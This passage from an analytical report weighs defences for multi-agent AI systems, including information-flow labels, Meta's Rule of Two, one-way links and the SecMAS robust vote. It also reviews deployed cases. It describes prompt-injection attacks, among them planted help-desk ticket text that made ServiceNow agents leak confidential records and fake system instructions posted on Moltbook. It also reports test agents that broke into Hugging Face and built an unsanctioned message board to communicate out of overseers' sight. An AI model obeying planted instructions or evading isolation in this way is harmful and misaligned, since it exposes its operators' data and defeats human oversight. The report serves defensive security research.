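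About 24 of those 34 points are lost to the variables and the quarantined model, before any check blocks anything. The paper's introduction gives 6.3% for this part of the loss without naming a model, which doesn't match its GPT-4o results. GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls that left its context untrusted. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled variables better and raised FIDES's success on travel tasks from 41% to 68% with checks on. Both models date from 2024, so the loss may be much smaller with current ones.

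Better models can't recover all of the loss, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

The gap also narrows during an attack, when the unprotected agent's average falls to 72.0% while FIDES with checks stays at about 50%. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives a message saying so and can continue with the user's task.

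#### What the labels don't cover

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* distinguishes injections that give an agent a different task from those that give it wrong answers while it does its assigned task. Labels are much better at stopping the first kind. For example, a hostile email can still make the quarantined model return an empty summary, which the agent will then send to the right person. A stricter policy could also require the message text to be trusted, but the agent could not then send summaries of untrusted emails.

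FIDES also allows some indirect leaks. An observer who sees which tools the agent calls may be able to infer something about the private data that led to those calls, and the security model leaves out timing. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because blocking every indirect leak would prevent an agent that had read anything private from using most tools with publicly visible effects.

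The design also assumes that the user is honest. It treats the user's requests as trusted instructions, so it offers no protection when a user directly asks for harmful work, as users did in the tests by Hagag and colleagues.

### Never all three at once

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in 2025, is simpler and needs no labels. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and making changes or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The reasoning is that an outsider can steal data only by getting text to the agent that hijacks it, and only if the agent has access to the data and a way to send it out.

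In a team, the rule has to cover the combined abilities of all agents that can pass information to each other, which in a star means the whole team. Suppose the web reader can open hostile pages and send requests to websites but has no private files, and the file reader has private files but no internet access. Each agent complies with the rule on its own. But if the orchestrator relays messages between them, an attacker can use instructions on a hostile page to request a private file and have the web reader send it out.

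The rule also doesn't prevent all harm by agents with only two abilities. An agent that can read untrusted pages and publish text may post a falsehood planted in those pages, even without access to private data.

In the FIDES tests, the basic agent with checks lost access to many tools once it had read untrusted data, and its average success on benign tasks fell from 84.3% to 41.9%. The drop ranged from 73 points in Slack tasks to none in travel tasks, where the policy allowed many tools as long as no private data leaked. Of the FIDES results, these come closest to measuring how much Meta's rule would reduce task success, but they are only a rough guide because the rule restricts agents differently.

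Human approval could recover some of the lost tasks, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who get frequent requests confirm them out of fatigue, and that attackers can manipulate the approver.

### One-way links

Designers can enforce the same separation by removing links. If a planner sends instructions to a web reader but receives nothing back, no text from the web can reach the planner, but the planner can't change its plan in response to what the web reader finds.

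Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by how the agent must use the data. Their percentages correspond to 26 tasks that only pass data along unread, such as forwarding three emails, and 51 that need a model to process the data but don't require the planner to see it. In the remaining 20, the next step depends on the data's content, such as adding a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. A strict one-way link would rule out those 20, about a fifth of the total. They make up 5% of office tasks and 44% of banking tasks.

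The classification by Costa and colleagues is approximate. They classed none of the travel tasks as solvable by an agent that can only pass variables along, but such an agent completed 43% of them.

The direction to remove depends on the harm the designer wants to prevent. If the concern is theft, the designer can keep only the link from the web reader to the file reader. Planted text can still reach the agent with private files, but that agent can't pass the files back to the web reader. If the concern is tampering, the designer can keep only the link from the file reader to the web reader. This keeps planted text away from the file reader, but private data can still reach an agent that can send it out.

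### Many messages, few consequences

A permission check can let a team keep all its links. In the five-agent mesh, planted text has 16 routes from the web reader to the terminal. Closing them all by cutting links would mean removing at least four of the 20. The designer could remove every link out of the web reader, but the web reader could then not report its findings to any other agent. A single check in front of the terminal covers all 16 routes. The planted text could then reach and persuade every agent in the mesh, a complete outbreak in the epidemic model, without causing the terminal to run the attacker's program.

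More interaction between agents still gives planted text more ways to spread, but if the check works, no agent the text reaches will do the prohibited harm. Harm that the policy permits can still become more likely as the text spreads.

The density of connections matters again if the labels are unreliable. Yang and colleagues warn that a chain of individually valid exchanges can be unsafe as a whole when a summary, a translation or a delegated task drops the record of where information came from. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of losing its label. Over three rounds, a five-agent mesh sends 60 messages, so there is a 45% chance that at least one loses its label. A one-way chain used three times sends 12 messages, which lowers the chance to 11%. Most lost labels wouldn't lead to harm, but an attacker would have more of them to exploit in a mesh.

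Even with reliable labels, too much interaction lowers success on benign tasks before it raises risk. If every agent reads every message, one untrusted page can make all the agents untrusted after a single round, and none of them can then order a consequential action. Confidentiality labels have a similar effect, because each combination of private sources can shorten the list of permitted readers. Passing variables by name avoids much of this, since an agent can forward a page without reading it.

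### Redundant agents and robust votes

To guard against wrong answers, which permission checks don't detect, a designer can give the same job to several agents and choose the final answer by a method that a few hostile agents can't control.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, propose an aggregation rule called SecMAS. An orchestrator gives each part of a task to a group of agents with the same role, and they answer independently. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two answers can then be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when their lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ. If a group has *m* agents, of which at most *f* are hostile, SecMAS gives each answer the score

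sum of its similarities to the m − f − 2 most similar other answers

and selects the answer with the highest score.

With ten agents and *f* = 2, the rule compares each answer with its six closest neighbours. Suppose the honest answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the two hostile answers are identical but have a similarity of 0.5 to the honest ones. An honest answer scores 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. A hostile one scores 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, because only one of its six neighbours is the other hostile answer.

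#### Results against an attacker who knows the rule

Wang and colleagues built teams for education, finance, healthcare, law and news. Each team had an orchestrator and four groups of ten agents. In each of 500 tasks, two agents in one group were hostile. In the hardest test, the attacker knew the honest agents' answers, the aggregation rule and the orchestrator's model, and used a copy of the system to refine the hostile agents' answers.

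SecMAS gave a wrong final answer in at most 2% of tasks in any field and never gave the attacker's chosen answer. DecentLLMs, a rule designed to tolerate Byzantine agents, has several models score each answer and selects the one with the best robust average. Under the same attack, it gave wrong answers in 90% to 94% of tasks and the attacker's chosen answer in 80% to 85%.

The confidence-weighted vote that had earlier coped with 85.7% faulty agents also did badly, although only two agents in ten were hostile. Attacks meant to cause any wrong answer succeeded 94% of the time when agents stated their own confidence and 83% of the time when a trained model estimated it. In both cases, the attacker had prepared for the other version of the vote. A vote's success against faulty agents is therefore poor evidence that it will withstand agents that tailor their answers to the voting rule.

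GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tasks and reference answers, helped refine the attacks, and judged the results, so any bias in that model could affect several parts of the test. A second model, Claude Opus 5, verified the reference answers.

Other tests varied the make-up of the groups and averaged the results over all five fields:

- Attack success fell slightly as groups grew, with the hostile share fixed at 20% for groups of five to twenty. Because the number of hostile agents grew too, this says little about adding honest agents to a group. With one agent per group, the attacker controlled the only answer and always succeeded.
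- Attack success fell as the number of underlying models rose from two to eight. This fits the earlier point that agents built on one model tend to fail together.
- Attack success rose with the number of hostile agents, though it remained very low for SecMAS when three agents in ten were hostile.

#### What the proof guarantees

Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far SecMAS can be led astray. If every honest answer has a similarity of more than 1 − *ε* to the correct answer, the selected answer has a similarity of more than

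1 − C²ε, where C = 1 + 2√((m − f − 2)/(m − 2f − 1))

The full theorem also includes the probability that the honest answers are this good. For ten agents with *f* = 2, *C*² is about 10.2. If the honest answers have a similarity of at least 0.95, the selected answer has a similarity of at least 0.49. If they have a similarity of only 0.8, the lower bound is −1.04, which is below the lowest possible cosine similarity and so rules out no answer.

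In tests without an attack, the final answers had an average similarity of about 0.8 to the reference answers, even when the judge accepted them as correct. The proof gives little or no protection in that case, unless the answers to individual parts were much closer. The experiments are therefore better evidence for SecMAS than the proof. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can fail when honest answers are poor and that stronger adaptive attacks may then succeed.

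Similarity is also an imprecise measure of correctness. Two financial reports that differ in one figure may have nearly identical embeddings, even if that figure is the only part that matters.

With two hostile agents in ten, SecMAS was vulnerable when *f* was 1 but resisted attacks when it was 2 or more. The reason isn't obvious from the scoring formula. With *f* = 1, each honest answer still has seven honest neighbours to fill its seven places, and a hostile answer has to resemble at least six honest ones, compared with five when *f* = 2. Wang and colleagues recommend *f* = *m*/2 − 1, which is 4 for ten agents. That value did not clearly harm benign performance, but it increases *C*² to 25 and makes the proven limit much weaker.

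#### Costs and hidden dependence

On benign tasks, SecMAS performed about as well as the other rules. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, it averaged between 0.88 and 0.90 in the five fields, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for the others. But every rule used ten agents for each role, so switching from a system with one agent per role would take about ten times as many model calls for each part of the task.

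The extra agents don't need many extra links. A team of 41 agents in which only the orchestrator exchanges messages with the others has a density of about 0.05. In these tests, redundant agents that didn't communicate directly with each other reduced the harm a hostile member could do, so adding agents can improve security with the right aggregation rule.

The rule depends on an honest orchestrator and an honest majority in each group. If ten web readers open the same poisoned page and all believe it, SecMAS will give the false answer a high score and select it. Yang and colleagues also note that any guarantee stated as a fraction of the group depends on who may join. If two hostile agents in a group of ten can create eight more, they control ten of the eighteen votes.

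The vote also has to happen before the agents act. If each of ten coders can run its own program, one hostile coder can do the damage before the orchestrator compares any answers, as under the any-agent rule. The vote protects the terminal only if the coders cannot run code any other way and the terminal accepts only the selected program.

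## What has been seen in deployed systems

Researchers chose which agents could exchange messages in the experiments above, but in deployed systems a default setting may determine this. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. In its Now Assist product, AI agents can find each other and share work. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported that text planted in a help-desk ticket could make one of these agents enlist a more powerful one.

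### Agents that enlist each other

Agents in Now Assist can enlist each other. When one can't finish a task alone, an orchestrator searches its team for another that can. This requires three conditions, all of which the default settings met. The underlying model has to support discovery. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the product groups them automatically when an administrator deploys them to the same chat channel. Each agent also has to be discoverable, which newly published agents are by default.

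Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then created an ordinary user who could write tickets but not read other people's. That user's ticket contained instructions for any agent reading it to copy the description of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, and to look for other agents if it couldn't do so itself. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the confidential text ended up in the ordinary user's ticket.

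ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attack got past the access rules because, by default, the agents act with the permissions of whoever starts the task, even if someone else wrote the text they read. In other tests, planted text led agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and email records to outsiders. The attacker didn't need to know which agents the company had, because the orchestrator looked for a suitable one.

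The link mattered here because the first agent's job was only to read and summarise. But a single agent with both sets of tools could have acted on the planted text in the same ticket. The case therefore shows that a link can give planted text authority it would otherwise lack, but not that a team is more exposed than a single agent with the same tools.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risk. Neither AppOmni nor The Hacker News (2025), which covered the finding, reports a change to the defaults. Costello advises customers to require human approval for tools that edit records or send email, and to split agents into small teams. Twelve agents in one team form 132 directed pairs in which one could enlist the other, while four teams of three form only 24. The split stops Costello's attack only if it separates the agent that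 reads tickets from the one that edits records. (A permission check on the editing tool could stop it without splitting the team.)

Costello ran these attacks as tests and reported no customer who had suffered one. AppOmni also has a commercial interest in the finding, since on November 19 it announced a product for monitoring ServiceNow's agents (AppOmni, 2025). CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow did patch a separate flaw in the same agent components in 2025 and said it had no evidence of earlier exploitation. A patch removes a flaw once customers install it, but a risky default that the vendor considers correct can stay in place until each customer changes it.

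### Attacks that real attackers wrote

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 real attempts to plant instructions for AI agents on GitHub and replayed them offline against five models with simulated tools, allowing one response each. All the attempts failed against four of the models. The smallest and fastest model, gpt-5.6-luna, complied with eight, one of them only in part.

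Most of those successes involved agents that sort incoming bug reports and requests, a job much like that of ServiceNow's ticket reader. Developers have good reason to use a small, fast model here, because the agent runs on every new item. The GitHub attacks targeted single agents, so they are not direct evidence about links between agents. In a team, though, the agent with the smallest model may be the one that reads the most text from strangers, and whatever it passes on reaches the other agents as a message from within the team.

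Removing hidden comments from the text stopped every attack that had previously succeeded, but would also remove legitimate instructions that some projects hide there. The researchers warn that their results don't predict how often such attacks succeed in practice, since deployed agents may run on older or smaller models.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, is a discussion site where AI agents post and comment. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, the product in the controlled study by Jamshidi and colleagues. Three groups measured how often agents on the site encountered text that was harmful or gave instructions.

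*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to classify posts from the first 17 days, and a security expert then reviewed the posts it marked as malicious. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 days of posts and comments, and labelled each one automatically by its similarity to posts that people had already classified. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) searched posts for words that prompt an action, such as "run", "should" and "how to".

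| Study | Items classified | What it counted | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 18.3% |
| 10a Labs | 228,684 posts | Malicious only | 1.5% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Toxic, manipulative or malicious | 27.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 2.5 million posts and comments | Malicious only | 7.2% |
| Manik and Wang | 39,026 posts | Words that prompt an action | 18.4% |

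The two figures near 18% match by coincidence. Manik and Wang's word list would flag a harmless recipe as readily as an attack, while most of the posts that 10a Labs flagged were manipulative rhetoric, the category on which its reviewers and its classifier disagreed most. The malicious category is more relevant to attacks on agents, since it includes scams, requests for passwords, and posts offering a "one command" sign-up that would download and run a stranger's program. The two studies define this category almost identically, but their rates differ by a factor of nearly five. The difference could come from the comments, the longer period or the labelling method, so the true rate is uncertain even for this one site.

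A few accounts produced much of the harmful material. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that ten of 30,528 authors wrote 20.5% of it. In the data from 10a Labs, two accounts, probably run by one person, produced 7,179 posts on a single day, including 4,999 in one minute. Of those, 1,884 carried fake system instructions telling agents to upvote and follow. This happened before Moltbook required new posts to pass a test meant to keep humans out, though 10a Labs notes that people could get past it. The rates therefore partly reflect how much a few operators posted.

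#### Did other agents obey?

None of the three studies can show whether agents carried out the harmful instructions. An agent that reads a post and runs the command on its owner's computer may leave no trace on Moltbook. Manik and Wang found that posts containing instructions drew a larger share of cautionary replies than other posts did. However, they identified caution by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky", and a warning from one agent doesn't show that the others ignored the instruction.

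Agents on Moltbook had little visible interaction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 59.6% of posts received no comments and that 64.6% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post. They counted about 1.15 million directed pairs of agents that had interacted. If all those pairs were among the 120,811 accounts that posted, the interaction density was about 0.00008. This density understates how far an attack could spread, because one post can reach thousands of readers who never reply.

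The density figure leaves out the link between Moltbook's server and every agent that follows the site's set-up instructions. Each of these agents fetches a file from the server every 30 minutes and carries out the steps listed there, which makes the site the hub of a very large star network. Around March 1, Moltbook rewrote the file and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts fell by 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day.

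Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the fall to the new instruction. That is plausible, but they had only four days of data after the change and no group of agents that kept the old file. Daily volume was also unstable, having more than doubled after an earlier change in late February. Their broader conclusion that agents ignore advice until it becomes a step in the file has weaker support. Once the file included an instruction to upvote comments the agents enjoyed, the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

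Even so, this is the best evidence from Moltbook that a link changed what agents did, and that link ran from the platform to the agents. An attacker who controlled that file could send instructions to all the agents within half an hour, without relying on any agent to pass them on.

### Links that nobody designed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, which they had built inside a shared service for installing software.

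The specified layout had a density of zero. If all 1,200 agents had read everything on the board, they would have formed about 1.4 million directed links, giving a density of 1. The actual density was probably well below 1, but a security analysis based on the specified layout would have left out the board entirely. Operators therefore have to measure density while the agents are running and include any storage or service the agents share, as Destefanis and Aste did with their coding teams' files.

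### Why cases can't give a rate

Costello's test is a single case, but it is enough to prove that text in a ticket can reach an agent that edits records. Estimating how much risk the link adds would also require knowing how many companies use linked agents without harm, and how often similar companies without the links come to harm.

Suppose investigators learn of 20 breaches, 18 of them in systems where agents can discover each other. If 90% of all systems have discovery switched on, which is plausible for a default setting, this is the split we would expect if discovery made no difference. If only half have it on, the same 20 breaches would mean that systems with discovery suffer breaches at nine times the rate of those without it.

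Even with a correct count of deployments, it would be hard to tell whether connecting agents leads to more breaches. Companies that connect their agents may also give them more powerful tools or more work, and either could raise the number of breaches. Security companies look for flaws in popular products and publish the attacks that work, while failed attacks on live systems may go unnoticed.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison with a single agent, but many don't. In their survey, Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of failures that could also happen to a single agent, and only six tested one. In the other 15, the attack succeeded against a team, but it might have succeeded just as often against a single agent. Yang and colleagues also warn that a vulnerability shown in a laboratory may not be common in deployed systems.

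Membership was also more open in the deployed cases than in the experiments. Of the 44 evaluation works, 42 fixed the team's members in advance, and the other two let a system create a limited number of new agents under one administrator. On Moltbook and on the unsanctioned board, agents kept joining while the system ran.

### What operators would have to record

To measure the effect of a link between agents, an operator would need to record every task, including uneventful ones, along with which links were permitted and which the agents used. The record should also include planted instructions that failed, because an operator who keeps only the successful attacks can't tell whether a linked system is easier to hijack or simply receives more attempts.

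For each attack, the operator would need to know which event led to which. Yang and colleagues recommend recording this in a graph. Its points are messages, memory entries, tool results and delegated tasks, and its lines show where data, control or authority passed from one to the next. The graph should start at the first thing the attacker influenced and end at a confirmed harm. In the ServiceNow test, it would run from the planted ticket, through the first agent and the orchestrator's choice of helper, to the altered record. Of the 44 evaluation works, 20 kept full records of what the agents did, but only one of those 20 turned its records into such a graph.

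The graph can show the path of an attack, but it doesn't prove that the attack needed every link. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend controlled replays, such as running the same ticket again with discovery switched off. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to have similar access, including complete transcripts and the ability to run the models involved in comparable situations. Complete records are hard to get. METR received more than a thousand transcripts from the July incident, but they still missed a small fraction of the agents' communication.

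The most direct comparison would be a trial in which the operator turns discovery off for a randomly chosen half of its tasks. Harm is likely to be rare, so the trial would have to be large. If planted text caused harm in one task in 10,000 without discovery and two in 10,000 with it, the operator would need about 235,000 independent tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large vendor might run that many tasks, but most of its customers would have to pool their records.

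Operators could learn something from far fewer tasks by planting harmless, marked instructions in randomly chosen tickets and counting how often an agent acts on them. This would measure how far a known instruction spreads with and without the link. Operators would still need the record of real attempts to learn how often attackers try and how good their instructions are.
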